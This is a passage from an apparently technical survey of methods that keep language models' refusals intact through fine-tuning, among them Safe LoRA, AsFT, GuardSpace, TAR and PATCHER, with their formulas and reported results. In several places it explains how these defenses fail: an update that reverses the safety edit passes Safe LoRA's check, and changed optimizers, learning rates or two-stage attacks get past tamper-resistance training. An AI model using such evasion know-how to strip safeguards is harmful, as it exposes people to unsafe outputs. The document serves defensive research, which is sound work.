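$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 0.01 \\ 0.02 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{C} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With a threshold of 0.35, three possible updates fare as follows:

| Update | Projection | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
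| (0.03, -0.01) | (0.002, 0.004) | 0.14 | Replaced by its projection |
| (0.01, 0.03) | (0.014, 0.028) | 0.99 | Kept |
| (-0.01, -0.02) | (-0.01, -0.02) | 1.00 | Kept |

The last update exactly cancels the safety edit and returns the weights to those of the base model. It passes Safe LoRA's check because projection treats an update and its negative the same way. Safe LoRA can therefore catch updates in other directions, but not a reversal of the safety edit.

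For their main results, Hsu and colleagues used an approximation that is about 250 times faster to compute:

$$C = \frac{V V^\top}{\lVert V \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert V \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $V$. This also changes the size of the result. In the example, it shrinks the first update's projection by another factor of 45, to about $(0.00004, 0.00009)$. For a square matrix, the average factor by which $C$ scales a direction equals the root-mean-square entry of $V$. Safety training usually moves each weight by much less than 1, so the approximation probably erases most of any update it is applied to.

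The results on purely harmful data fit this reading. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and then projected every update. The attack success rate fell from 95.8% to 3.0%, and a score for general conversation rose from 4.5 to 6.3 out of 10. Both final figures match the original model's, so undoing the fine-tuning altogether would have given the same results.

A mixture of useful and harmful data is a better test, because the method then has to preserve what the model learns from the useful data. Hsu and colleagues combined 1,000 conversations to summarize with 100 harmful examples, so about 9% of the data was harmful. With a threshold of 0.35, the method projected 11% of the updates. This reduced the attack success rate from 45.5% to 8.8%, while the summary quality score fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%. When the model was fine-tuned on the harmless Alpaca data,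 the method reduced the attack success rate from 86.7% to 6.7%. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method had to project about 35% of the updates to reduce the rate on the mixed data from 20.6% to 10.3%.

Adding ten safety examples to the training set is much simpler and did about as well on the mixed data, bringing the rate to 10.3% for Llama-2 and 8.5% for Llama-3. The rate stayed at 80% on Alpaca, where ten examples are a tiny share of the 50,000.

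The outcome also depends on the threshold. In data from an earlier version of the *Safe LoRA* paper, raising the threshold from 0.35 to 0.5 increased the share of projected updates from 11% to 48%, and at 0.8 the method projected all of them. *CSULoRA* (2026) starts from the same difference between aligned and base weights, but gradually shrinks the parts of an update that fit this difference poorly instead of abruptly removing them.

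### Whether the difference isolates safety

Safe LoRA relies on the assumption that the difference between the chat model's weights and the base model's weights is specific to safety. But that difference also contains the other changes that turned a text predictor into an assistant, including those that taught it to follow instructions. Ponkshe and colleagues' tests, described earlier, count against the assumption because harmful and harmless updates overlapped equally with this difference.

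Hsu and colleagues also computed the difference by subtracting a chat model that had lost its refusals through harmful fine-tuning, instead of the base model. This difference should leave out most of the instruction training, yet the results were nearly identical. Both differences may contain the same safety directions, or any small $V$ may shrink updates to almost nothing, whatever its directions. Repeating the test with a random matrix of the same size would help distinguish these explanations.

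The exact formula has a different problem. If $V$ is square and invertible, $\hat{C}$ simplifies to the identity matrix and leaves every update unchanged. Yet in one comparison, the exact version lowered the average harmfulness rating after harmful fine-tuning from 4.66 to 1.18 on a scale from 1 to 5. Either the actual difference matrices were not invertible, or they were nearly singular and rounding errors in inverting them contributed to the result.

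### AsFT

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, apply a similar idea during training. Instead of projecting the finished update, they add a penalty for the part that Safe LoRA would discard:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \,\lVert (I - \hat{C})\,\Delta W \rVert_2.$$

Training can still move the weights in a penalized direction if this helps the task enough, and the other weights can adjust to compensate for the restriction. They can't adjust if a projection is applied after training instead.

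The argument for AsFT is that safety occupies a "narrow safety basin". Yang and colleagues moved the weights of three models along the alignment direction (the direction from base to chat model) and along directions found by harmful fine-tuning. Llama-2 tolerated a move 13 times as long along the alignment direction as along the harmful ones, Qwen-2 one 44 times as long and Gemma-2 one 67 times as long. This is good evidence that harmful fine-tuning finds unusually dangerous directions, but not that every direction perpendicular to the alignment direction is dangerous. Yang and colleagues note that harmful updates were almost exactly perpendicular to it, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. But both figures are practically zero, and with billions of weights, nearly any update, harmful or harmless, is almost perpendicular to a single chosen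 direction.

If the alignment direction is only one among so many, AsFT's penalty covers nearly every possible change to the weights, and AsFT would work mostly by keeping the model close to where it started. The researchers also tried penalizing movement along the alignment direction instead. This did not reduce harmfulness, as one would expect if that penalty covered only a tiny part of the update. Comparing AsFT with an equally strong penalty on the whole update would show whether the direction matters.

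AsFT did well in its developers' tests. They fine-tuned four models on 1,000 examples of a news classification task, 10% of them replaced with harmful examples, and measured the share of unsafe replies to new harmful requests. That share averaged 43.1% after ordinary LoRA, 12.2% with Safe LoRA and 7.6% with AsFT, while accuracy on the task was 88.3%, 84.8% and 87.8% respectively. When 20% of the examples were harmful, Llama-2 gave unsafe replies to 46.8% of requests after ordinary training and 6.0% with AsFT. A variant for models without a public base version uses harmful data to estimate which directions weight updates should avoid. It was less effective, lowering the average unsafe share for Llama-2 from 14.8% to 9.0%, compared with 3.2% for standard AsFT.

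### Protecting the response to harmful prompts

A provider can avoid the aligned-minus-base difference altogether by recording how the model handles harmful prompts and preserving that. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, run about 300 harmful prompts with safe replies through the model and collect each layer's outputs. They find the 32 main directions of those outputs, put them in the columns of a matrix $U$, and restrict the weight change to

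$$\Delta W = (I - U U^\top)(BA - B_0 A_0),$$

where $B_0$ and $A_0$ are the starting values of the LoRA matrices. The factor on the left stays fixed during training and blocks anything that the update would write to the 32 directions.

Li and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on Alpaca, which contains no harmful examples. The share of unsafe replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 0% to 31.7% with LoRA at rank 32, 14.5% with Safe LoRA and 4.4% with SaLoRA. For Llama-3.1-8B, the shares after training were 8.7% with LoRA, 6.7% with Safe LoRA and 1.4% with SaLoRA. After Llama-2 was trained on a set of commonsense questions, its average accuracy was 62.3% with SaLoRA and 60.5% with LoRA. SaLoRA's accuracy was partly due to starting weights chosen to suit the task, without which it learned less than LoRA. The harmful test prompts came from the same collection as the 300 used to build the restriction,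 so these results may overstate how well it works on unfamiliar requests.

An update restricted in this way can still react to a harmful prompt, as long as it writes its reaction somewhere else. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, stop it from reacting at all. Their method, GuardSpace, puts the restriction on the input side:

$$\Delta W = (BA - B_0 A_0)\,P, \qquad PX = 0,$$

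where the columns of $X$ are a layer's inputs on harmful prompts. $P$ keeps only the input directions that those prompts never use, which form their null space. It follows that $\Delta W X = 0$, and the layer's response to those prompts stays the same however long training continues. If every trained layer obeys the restriction, so does the whole model's response.

For instance, if harmful prompts always produced inputs of the form $(x, 0)$, then $P$ would delete the first number and pass on the second. The guarantee covers only prompts like the ones in $X$. The update could still affect the output for a new harmful prompt with the input $(5, 1)$, because $P$ would pass on the 1. If $X$ contained too many varied prompts, their inputs would use every direction and leave no null space. A practical version therefore has to count directions that the prompts barely use as part of the null space,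 which makes the guarantee only approximate.

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using school mathematics problems with 10% harmful examples:

| Training method | Unsafe replies | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4.4% | 13.0% |
| LoRA | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Safe LoRA | 36.0% | 23.6% |
| AsFT | 14.4% | 26.0% |
| GuardSpace | 3.6% | 28.0% |

With 20% harmful examples, the rate of unsafe replies was 60.0% for LoRA, 20.8% for AsFT and 2.4% for GuardSpace. On four other models, with 10% harmful examples, GuardSpace lowered the average rate from 53.5% to 7.6%, close to the 6.7% those models had before fine-tuning. GuardSpace also starts training from the parts of the weights that matter least on harmful prompts, but this contributes little to safety. Removing the projection raised the rate for Llama-2 to 52.0%, while removing this starting point raised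 it only to 5.2%. Building $P$ from 120 prompts left the rate at 24.8%, and 220 prompts were enough to bring it down to 4.4%.

This is the clearest success among the methods that restrict updates. It only requires harmful prompts to resemble one another more than they resemble the new task, so safety doesn't need its own subspace. The restriction might also block useful learning for a company whose customers need the model to handle dangerous-sounding material, such as security reports.

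### Constraining hidden states and refusal words

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, published in April, argue that restricting weights alone is not enough. If a layer's weights change by $\Delta W$ and its input changes by $\Delta h$, its output before the nonlinear step changes by approximately

$$W_0\,\Delta h + \Delta W\,h_0.$$

In a single layer, the first term can be large even when $\Delta W$ is zero. Across a whole model, however, a layer's input for a given prompt can change only if some earlier weights have changed, so a restriction that held exactly in every layer would remove both terms. The argument therefore applies to restrictions that are approximate or cover only some of the weights.

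Their own weight restriction is of that kind. It resembles GuardSpace's but covers only the output matrix of each MLP layer, and it still allows updates in directions that harmful prompts use slightly, so they add a penalty on hidden states. They use a sparse autoencoder to find features linked to refusal, and training penalizes changes to those features on harmful prompts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

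They call the combination CWAC and tested it with larger shares of harmful data than most. These are the rates of unsafe replies from Llama-2-7B after training on a task that classifies the sentiment of film reviews:

| Harmful share of the data | Ordinary training | AsFT | CWAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72.7% | 38.5% | 10.5% |
| 10% | 78.9% | 39.9% | 20.0% |
| 20% | 74.9% | 43.6% | 22.6% |
| 50% | 82.0% | 45.8% | 30.8% |

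Task accuracy stayed near 94% with CWAC. Each half of the method helped on its own, but using both worked best. At a high learning rate, though, unsafe replies rose to 68% even with CWAC.

AsFT looks much worse here than in its developers' tests, where the rate on the same task with 10% harmful data was 6.0%. Peng and colleagues used different harmful data, and ordinary training also did more damage in their tests (78.9% against 48.0%). The results also differ in ways that are harder to explain. After ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics, Llama-2-7B's accuracy was 70.8% in Peng and colleagues' tests and 23.8% in Yang and colleagues'. Comparisons within one paper are therefore more useful than comparisons between papers, but Peng and colleagues did not include GuardSpace in theirs.

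In another paper from April 2026, Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, leave the weights and hidden states free and restrict only the scores of a few words. They chose "I", "cannot" and "can't", which are common in refusals. If $\ell_{t,k}$ is the original model's score for word $k$ at position $t$ and $\ell'_{t,k}$ is the score during fine-tuning, the loss for a text of $T$ tokens is

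$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{T} \sum_{t,k} (\ell_{t,k} - \ell'_{t,k})^2.$$

The method needs no harmful prompts, because it compares the scores on the customer's own data. Training took 1.34 times as long as with LoRA. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2 gave unsafe replies 62.3% of the time with LoRA and 0% with the penalty on "I". Llama-3 gave them 47.3% of the time with LoRA and 4.0% with penalties on both "I" and "cannot". Accuracy on commonsense questions was slightly higher than LoRA's at rank 16 and much higher at larger ranks, where LoRA became unstable.

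Bach and Tran also found that penalizing changes to the scores of random words made models safer. Protecting the refusal words may therefore matter less than keeping the model close to the original, as may be the case for AsFT. Which explanation is right affects how far a provider can trust the method with a new task, because a task that requires large changes to the model would conflict more with a general restriction than with one that protects only refusals.

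### When the trainer can turn the restriction off

All these methods depend on whoever trains the model keeping the restriction on, so they don't protect against an attacker who downloads the weights and runs ordinary fine-tuning. Releasing the model with SaLoRA's blocking matrix attached wouldn't help, because anyone with a copy can delete the matrix. Safe LoRA is even easier to avoid, since it does nothing until someone runs it on the finished update.

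CWAC makes more sense for closed models that a company fine-tunes on its own servers, because the customer supplies the data but can't switch off the restriction or undo it afterwards. The company also sets the learning rate, so it can avoid the settings at which CWAC failed. Peng and colleagues write that CWAC applies only to open-source models because it needs full access to weights and hidden states, but a company has that access to its own closed models.

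Hostile customers can still adapt their data, and Hsu and colleagues warn that attackers who know how Safe LoRA works may find ways around it. The main tests of all these methods used either ordinary data or openly harmful examples, many of which a company could screen out. A harder test of a hosted service would use conversations written to weaken refusals without any harmful content, like the ones that moderation tools missed in 2023.

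Among people who fine-tune open weights themselves, innocent users gain the most from these methods. A hospital that trains a model on its own records has no reason to remove the restriction. The extra requirements are also small: a copy of the base model for Safe LoRA, a few hundred harmful prompts for GuardSpace, or about a third more training time for Bach and Tran's penalty. Most such users probably don't know that harmless data can weaken refusals, so the methods would protect far more of them as defaults in popular fine-tuning software than as options they have to look for.

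## Training against simulated fine-tuning attacks

A developer who releases a model's weights has to prepare them for later training. RepNoise and LoX do this without running attacks. In another approach, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, measures how unsafe the copy has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the next copy attacked this way will be safer.

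In symbols, let $\mathcal{A}_b$ be the set of training procedures that cost at most $b$ and leave the model useful. The developer looks for weights that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{A \in \mathcal{A}_b} H(A(\theta)) \quad \text{with } U(\theta) \ge u.$$

The developer picks weights that keep harm low even when the attacker picks the most harmful fine-tuning procedure. Ordinary safety training minimizes only $H(\theta)$, the harm at release.

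Simulating an attack exposes a difference between the two versions of the tiny model used earlier to illustrate training speeds. Any loss based on hidden states or outputs has the same value for both versions, but a loss measured after a single attack step does not.

### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed this approach under the name "task blocking". They wanted a model that works well on its intended tasks but gives an attacker no head start on a harmful one. Let $D_n$ be $n$ examples of the harmful task, $M$ a measure of performance, $f$ any training procedure the attacker might use, and $\theta^r$ a set of random weights. The head start is

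$$\mathcal{E}_n(\theta) = \max_f M\bigl(f(\theta, D_n)\bigr) - \max_f M\bigl(f(\theta^r, D_n)\bigr).$$

If this is zero or less, the attacker might as well train a new model from scratch.

Their algorithm has two loops. The inner loop trains a copy of the model on the harmful task for a few steps. The outer loop changes the original weights to increase the copy's error on that task and reduce the original's error on the desired task. It also tunes the simulated attacker's learning rate and output layer, so that the attacks become stronger as the defense improves. On yes-or-no tasks, a classifier that is always wrong has a large error, but an attacker can flip its answers. The researchers therefore adjusted the copy's outputs in the attacker's favor before measuring the error.

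They tested this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, with short professional biographies. The model was meant to remain able to identify a person's profession but be hard to train to identify their gender. They first replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even a model with random weights could learn to identify gender from ten examples. The attacker could try 50 combinations of settings. However much data the attacker had, the blocked model learned to identify gender no better than a model with random weights, and it could still identify professions. An older method that removes information from hidden states without simulating fine-tuning had no apparent effect. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to block attacks of up to 1,000 steps.

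This was a small test with one pair of tasks, and a randomly initialized model is easy to match when the harmful task is a simple classification. Matching one would be far harder for a large language model, because training it from scratch means repeating its pretraining.

### How TAR works

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), begins by installing an ordinary safeguard that need not survive fine-tuning. For hazardous knowledge, they train the model's hidden states on dangerous text to point in random directions. Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction, whereas RMU pushes every token toward the same vector.

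The second phase makes the safeguard resistant. For hazardous knowledge it consists of 750 updates, each of which works as follows:

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps with a simulated attack.
2. At regular points along the way, measure a tamper-resistance loss on the copy, using text that the attack did not train on.
3. Average the gradients of these losses.
4. Measure a retain loss on the original weights, using harmless text.
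5. Update the original weights with a weighted sum of both gradients, and discard the copy.

The quantity to minimize is

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{A}\bigl[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(A(\theta))\bigr] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

TAR averages over simulated attacks, while the min-max problem is defined by the worst one. Measuring the loss at several points in a 64-step run lets that run serve as several shorter attacks, which saves a lot of computing.

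Step 3 uses a shortcut. The loss depends on the copy's weights, but the developer can only change the original ones. Suppose the attack takes $T$ steps of gradient descent on a harmful loss $L_-$, passing through the weights $z_0, z_1, \ldots, z_T$. The exact gradient with respect to the original weights is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_T) = \left[\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \bigl(I - \eta \nabla^2 L_-(z_t)\bigr)\right] \nabla \mathcal{L}(z_T),$$

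where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The second derivatives in the brackets are very expensive to compute for billions of weights. TAR replaces the whole product with the identity matrix, which amounts to assuming that a small change in the starting point shifts the end of the attack by the same amount. This is a first-order gradient.

With a single weight and a constant second derivative $m$, the product is $(1 - \eta m)^T$. If $\eta m = 0.001$, the product is 0.94 after 64 steps, and the shortcut makes the gradient about 7% too large. If $\eta m = 0.05$, the gradient is about 27 times its correct size. The attack then ends in nearly the same place wherever it starts, so moving the starting point has little effect. A model with many weights has directions of both kinds, and much of the first-order gradient may lie along directions where the starting point hardly matters.

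### Different losses for knowledge and refusal

The obvious tamper-resistance loss for hazardous knowledge rewards the attacked copy of the model for predicting hazardous text badly. Henderson and colleagues did something similar by maximizing the attacker's error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried it, the model learned to make the error rise sharply during the first few attack steps, but the attack then recovered. The error also has no upper limit, so training to maximize it can become unstable.

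They maximized entropy instead, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Llama-3 has 128,256 tokens, so its entropy can be at most $\ln 128{,}256 \approx 11.8$, which it reaches when it assigns every token the same probability. Its predictions then contain no information about the subject, not even about which answers are wrong. By the end of training with this loss, the simulated attacks made no progress at any of their 64 steps.

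For refusal, TAR uses the DPO loss instead of maximizing entropy, because a model that refuses has to produce a particular kind of coherent reply. The simulated attack trains a copy of the model on harmful answers. TAR then adjusts the original weights to reduce the DPO loss, which is lower when the attacked copy still prefers the refusal.

The retain loss is similar in both cases. If $h_\theta(x)$ is the model's hidden states on harmless text $x$ and $h_{\theta_0}(x)$ is their value before the second phase, it is

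$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary prediction error, which protects the outputs. The second keeps the hidden states in place.

### TAR's results and its cost

Tamirisa and colleagues attacked the biology version in 26 ways and the chemistry and cybersecurity versions in 24, mostly with 500 steps of fine-tuning. These are the scores on the corresponding WMDP tests:

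| Subject | No safeguard | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks, average | TAR after the most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 68% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 38% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 36% |

The averages are far better than those of older methods. RMU's biology score, for example, rose from 31.2% to 64.9%. But an attacker keeps the best result, so the last column matters more. In biology, the most successful attack recovered about 95% of the original model's lead over random guessing, and five others brought the score above 50%. In chemistry and cybersecurity, the most successful attacks recovered 57% and 51% of the lead.

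The resistance comes from training against simulated attacks. With only the initial safeguard, the model's average biology score after fine-tuning attacks was 61.6%. With only the simulated-attack training, the average was 35.5%, about as low as with both phases, but the model scored 47.3% before any attack.

TAR also made the model worse at other subjects. Its score on the unrelated parts of MMLU fell from 67.3% to 54.7% for the biology version, from 68.2% to 56.5% for chemistry and from 68.2% to 60.7% for cybersecurity. Reducing the weight on tamper resistance by three quarters kept the biology version at 62.5%, but the average score after attacks rose to 39.9%.

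Innocent users can still fine-tune the model on unrelated subjects. Training on economics raised the biology version's economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and its hazardous biology score only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But attacks that failed to recover hazardous knowledge also left the model with poor general ability. That helps the developer when the user is an attacker, but it would hurt a hospital whose data happened to overlap with the blocked subject. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that innocent users would have to keep such material out of their data.

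TAR did much less for refusal, where it brought a small gain under attack but substantially reduced safety and quality in ordinary use. After five attacks, the TAR model's average attack success rate on a set of jailbreak prompts was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat model. Before any attack, the TAR model's rate was higher, at 31.4% against 14.7%. Its conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

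### The corrected release

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues) originally made larger claims. The 2024 version reported that the safeguards withstood "thousands of steps" of fine-tuning and that the biology score averaged 31.3% after 28 attacks, some of them 5,000 steps long. The researchers later found two mistakes.

The first error was that the harmless data for the retain loss contained a significant amount of the material the model was supposed to forget. This left the model vulnerable to certain prompts. The code repository, *tamper-resistance* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), dates the corrected biology model to October 14, 2024.

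The second mistake concerned the order of the training examples. Each attack was supposed to shuffle its data differently, but a bug kept overriding the random seeds, so the test attacks used orders that had already appeared in the defense's training. After the researchers fixed the bug, the results of 1,000-step attacks varied with the data order, as outside testers had also noticed. The safeguard held consistently for about 500 steps, and the 2025 version claims resistance to "hundreds of steps".

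### Booster and AntiDote

Simulating 64 steps for every update is expensive, so some methods use a much simpler attack. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate a single step. They had in mind a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data and wants to prepare its model once instead of adding work to every customer's job. If $f$ is the loss on safe answers and $h$ the loss on harmful ones, Booster minimizes

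$$f(w) + \lambda\left[h(w) - h\!\left(w - \alpha \frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert \nabla h(w)\rVert}\right)\right].$$

The bracket measures how much one harmful step of length $\alpha$ would reduce the harmful loss. For a short step, this is about $\alpha \lVert \nabla h(w)\rVert$, so Booster mostly flattens the harmful loss around the released weights. Like TAR, it ignores second derivatives, and each update needs three passes through the model. Huang and colleagues report that it reduced average harmfulness by up to 17.26% compared with Vaccine and 20.08% compared with RepNoise, with similar accuracy on customers' tasks.

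A single simulated step is a poor guide to a long attack, because the loss can be flat where fine-tuning starts and steep soon after. Booster also isn't always faster overall. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) timed several methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Ordinary safety training took 1 hour, and TAR took 2.5 hours for 250 updates. Booster took 3.3 hours because it made 15,000 updates.

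The same paper describes AntiDote, which Sanyal, Ray and Mandal introduced in 2025. AntiDote trains a second network to produce harmful LoRA changes and then trains the model to withstand them. The second network replaces the inner training loop, but it produces only low-rank attacks.

### PATCHER

The paper's own method, PATCHER, simulates long attacks and saves computing by using each one many times. It alternates between two stages. In the attack stage, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers for 300 steps and subtracts the original weights from the result. The difference is the attack vector:

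$$\delta = \theta_{\text{att}} - \theta.$$

In the defense stage, the developer trains the original model for 1,000 steps to give safe answers, both as it stands and with the attack vector added to its weights:

$$L_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \alpha\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta).$$

The vector $\delta$ stays fixed throughout the stage, and the main experiments used $\alpha = 0.5$. After 1,000 steps the developer computes a new vector from the improved weights, and the cycle repeats 15 times. Computing the vectors takes 4,500 attack steps in total, whereas running a fresh 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 defense steps would take 4.5 million.

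One cycle is easy to follow with a single weight $s$ that serves as the model's refusal score for a dangerous prompt. Let the probability of refusal be

$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}},$$

so the model is more likely than not to refuse when $s$ is above zero. Training on a harmful answer with a learning rate of 1 lowers $s$ by $p(s)$ at each step. If $s$ starts at 5, eight such steps bring it down to -0.98, so the attack vector is -5.98.

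The developer now trains for refusal with this vector. At the released score of 5 the model already refuses more than 99% of the time, and ordinary safety training would have almost nothing left to correct. Nearly all the pressure to improve comes from the attacked copy. Three defense steps with a learning rate of 2 give:

| Defense step | Released score | Score with the attack vector added |
|---|---|---|
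| 0 | 5.00 | -0.98 |
| 1 | 5.73 | -0.25 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 6.72 | 0.74 |

The model is now safe against the old attack vector, which lowers its score by 5.98. But a new eight-step attack lowers the score by 7.05, from 6.72 to -0.32. Because the old vector is out of date, PATCHER has to compute a new one in each cycle.

In this example, the defense can only move the score farther from zero, much as LoX enlarges a safety edit. In a real model, a defense can also, for example, change the weights so that the same training moves the score less.

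### The two propositions on gradient error

PATCHER's developers offer a mathematical argument for long attacks and another for reusing them. Both concern the relative error of the gradient,

$$\sigma = \frac{\lVert \hat{g} - g \rVert}{\lVert g \rVert},$$

where $g$ is the exact gradient of the safe loss after the real attack and $\hat{g}$ is the gradient that the developer uses. If $\sigma$ is below 1, a small enough step in the direction of $\hat{g}$ is certain to help.

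The first proposition covers a simulated attack of $T_{\text{train}}$ steps and a real one of $T_{\text{test}}$ steps, where the real one is at least as long:

$$\sigma \le \eta\bigl[M_- T_{\text{test}} + M_+ G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})\bigr] + O(\eta^2).$$

$M_-$ and $M_+$ bound how sharply the harmful and safe losses can curve, and $G$ bounds the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. The first term comes from ignoring second derivatives. The second comes from stopping the simulated attack too early, and it shrinks as $T_{\text{train}}$ grows.

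The bound gives little indication of how much improvement to expect. Real attacks in the experiments usually lasted 2,000 steps, so lengthening the simulated attack from 50 steps to 300 reduces $T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}}$ only from 1,950 to 1,700, or 13%, and leaves the first term unchanged. Yet this change made PATCHER much more robust. Going beyond 300 steps brought smaller gains, although the bound keeps falling at the same rate. The proposition also assumes that the simulated attack uses the same data and learning rate as the real one, which a developer can't ensure.

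The second proposition concerns a vector that the developer has reused for $k$ steps. It assumes that both attacks have the same length $T$:

$$\sigma \le B_\eta + \eta^2 M_- M_+ T k + O(\eta^3),$$

where $B_\eta$ doesn't depend on $k$. Reuse adds only a term in $\eta^2$ because two small effects multiply. The weights drift a little during the defense stage, and the attack vector changes only slightly in response. In practice, reusing the vector for 500 steps instead of 200 made little difference, but 1,000 steps did some damage. The attack success rate on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, was 8.8% with 200 steps, 11.0% with 500 and 18.2% with 1,000. The main results used 1,000, so they probably understate what the method can do with more computing.

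### PATCHER's results

The main tests started from a Qwen2.5-1.5B model that could follow instructions but had no safety training. After adding a safeguard, the developers fine-tuned the model on school mathematics mixed with harmful examples, which made up a fifth of the data. They repeated this with harmful examples from three sources. The first also supplied the simulated attacks, though with different examples. These are the attack success rates on AdvBench:

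| Source of the harmful examples | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the simulated attacks | 56.0% | 18.2% |
| Second source | 70.4% | 37.1% |
| Third source | 76.1% | 71.4% |

Booster and TAR did no better than ordinary safety training in most of these tests. PATCHER's advantage was large for the first two sources but very small for the third. PATCHER did help against the third source on two other sets of requests, lowering the rate from 25.2% to 15.7% on one and from 71.1% to 57.3% on the other.

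The size of the advantage also depends on who judges the answers. The main results come from one language model, Qwen3-Max. By its judgment, PATCHER lowered the average rate over three sets of requests from 51.1% to 20.9% when the harmful examples came from the first source. Four other models judged the same experiment and found much smaller differences:

| Judge | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
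|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 16.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.4% | 15.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.5% | 11.5% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 13.5% | 10.2% |

A student also labeled 650 answers by hand and marked 137 as harmful, compared with 139 for Qwen3-Max. This suggests Qwen3-Max is about as strict as a person. The similar totals don't show whether Qwen3-Max made the same kinds of mistakes for both training methods, and unequal mistakes could have exaggerated the difference. All five judges favored PATCHER, so some benefit is likely, but it may be closer to 5 percentage points than to 30.

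Larger models remained more vulnerable. With the first source of harmful examples and Qwen3-Max as the judge, PATCHER reduced the AdvBench rate from 56.2% to 33.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 90.7% to 56.4% for Llama-3-8B. Training took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times as long when both stages ran at once on separate processors. The models could still learn mathematics, and their general knowledge after fine-tuning was at least as good. PATCHER also made the small Qwen model more resistant to jailbreak prompts. One automated attack succeeded 15.0% of the time, compared with 53.5% after ordinary safety training. RepNoise did not improve jailbreak resistance in the models it was applied to.

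### Attacks that the developer did not simulate

All these methods train against a limited set of attacks, but an attacker can choose any data, training length and optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). TAR's biology version trained against six kinds of simulated attack. The most effective later attacks against it included LoRA and unusual learning rates, neither of which was among the six.

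PATCHER's developers varied the attack in similar ways. These are average attack success rates over three sets of requests, as judged by Qwen3-Max:

| Change to the usual attack | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| General instructions in place of mathematics | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| A different optimizer | 55.7% | 44.9% |
| A higher learning rate | 79.9% | 64.4% |
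| A different training objective | 46.8% | 44.6% |

PATCHER kept some advantage in each row, but each of these changes at least doubled the success rate of attacks against it. Some other changes weakened the attacks.

Defenses seem to transfer better to longer attacks than to different kinds of attack. Henderson and colleagues blocked attacks of 1,000 steps after simulating attacks of 16, TAR usually withstood 500 steps after simulating 64, and PATCHER's advantage held steady as attacks on a fixed dataset grew longer. A long enough attack can still succeed. In the one-weight example, each attack step lowers the score by less than 1, so a model with a score of 8.5 will survive any eight-step attack, but twelve steps are enough to end its refusals.

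Min-max training works better when the attacker's options have a natural limit. Researchers have long used it to protect image classifiers against altered pictures, usually assuming that the attacker can change each picture only slightly. The developer can then search those small changes for the worst case. Someone who has a language model's weights faces no such limit, and gradient descent can't search over choices such as the dataset or the optimizer.

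The developer can simulate more attacks, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five datasets, four learning rates, three optimizers and three training lengths make 180 combinations. The TAR correction suggests that even the order of the examples can matter.

Adding a known attack to the simulations helps. A two-stage attack broke early versions of TAR, raising the biology score to 58.7% on average. After Tamirisa and colleagues included a short version of it in training, the same attack raised the score to only 29.7%, and the average score over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. They regard this as evidence that developers can patch such weaknesses one at a time. However, developers can patch an open-weight model this way only before release.

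## Making harmful fine-tuning slow or self-defeating

Training against simulated attacks protects a model mainly from attacks that resemble the simulated ones. A developer could instead try to make any harmful fine-tuning either ruin the model's usefulness to the attacker or take so many steps that the attacker gives up.

### Setting harmful and ordinary training against each other

Henderson and colleagues' "self-destructing" models gave an attacker no advantage in training them for a harmful task, but the attack did not destroy their general ability. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, a method meant to make a model lose that ability as it learns harmful answers.

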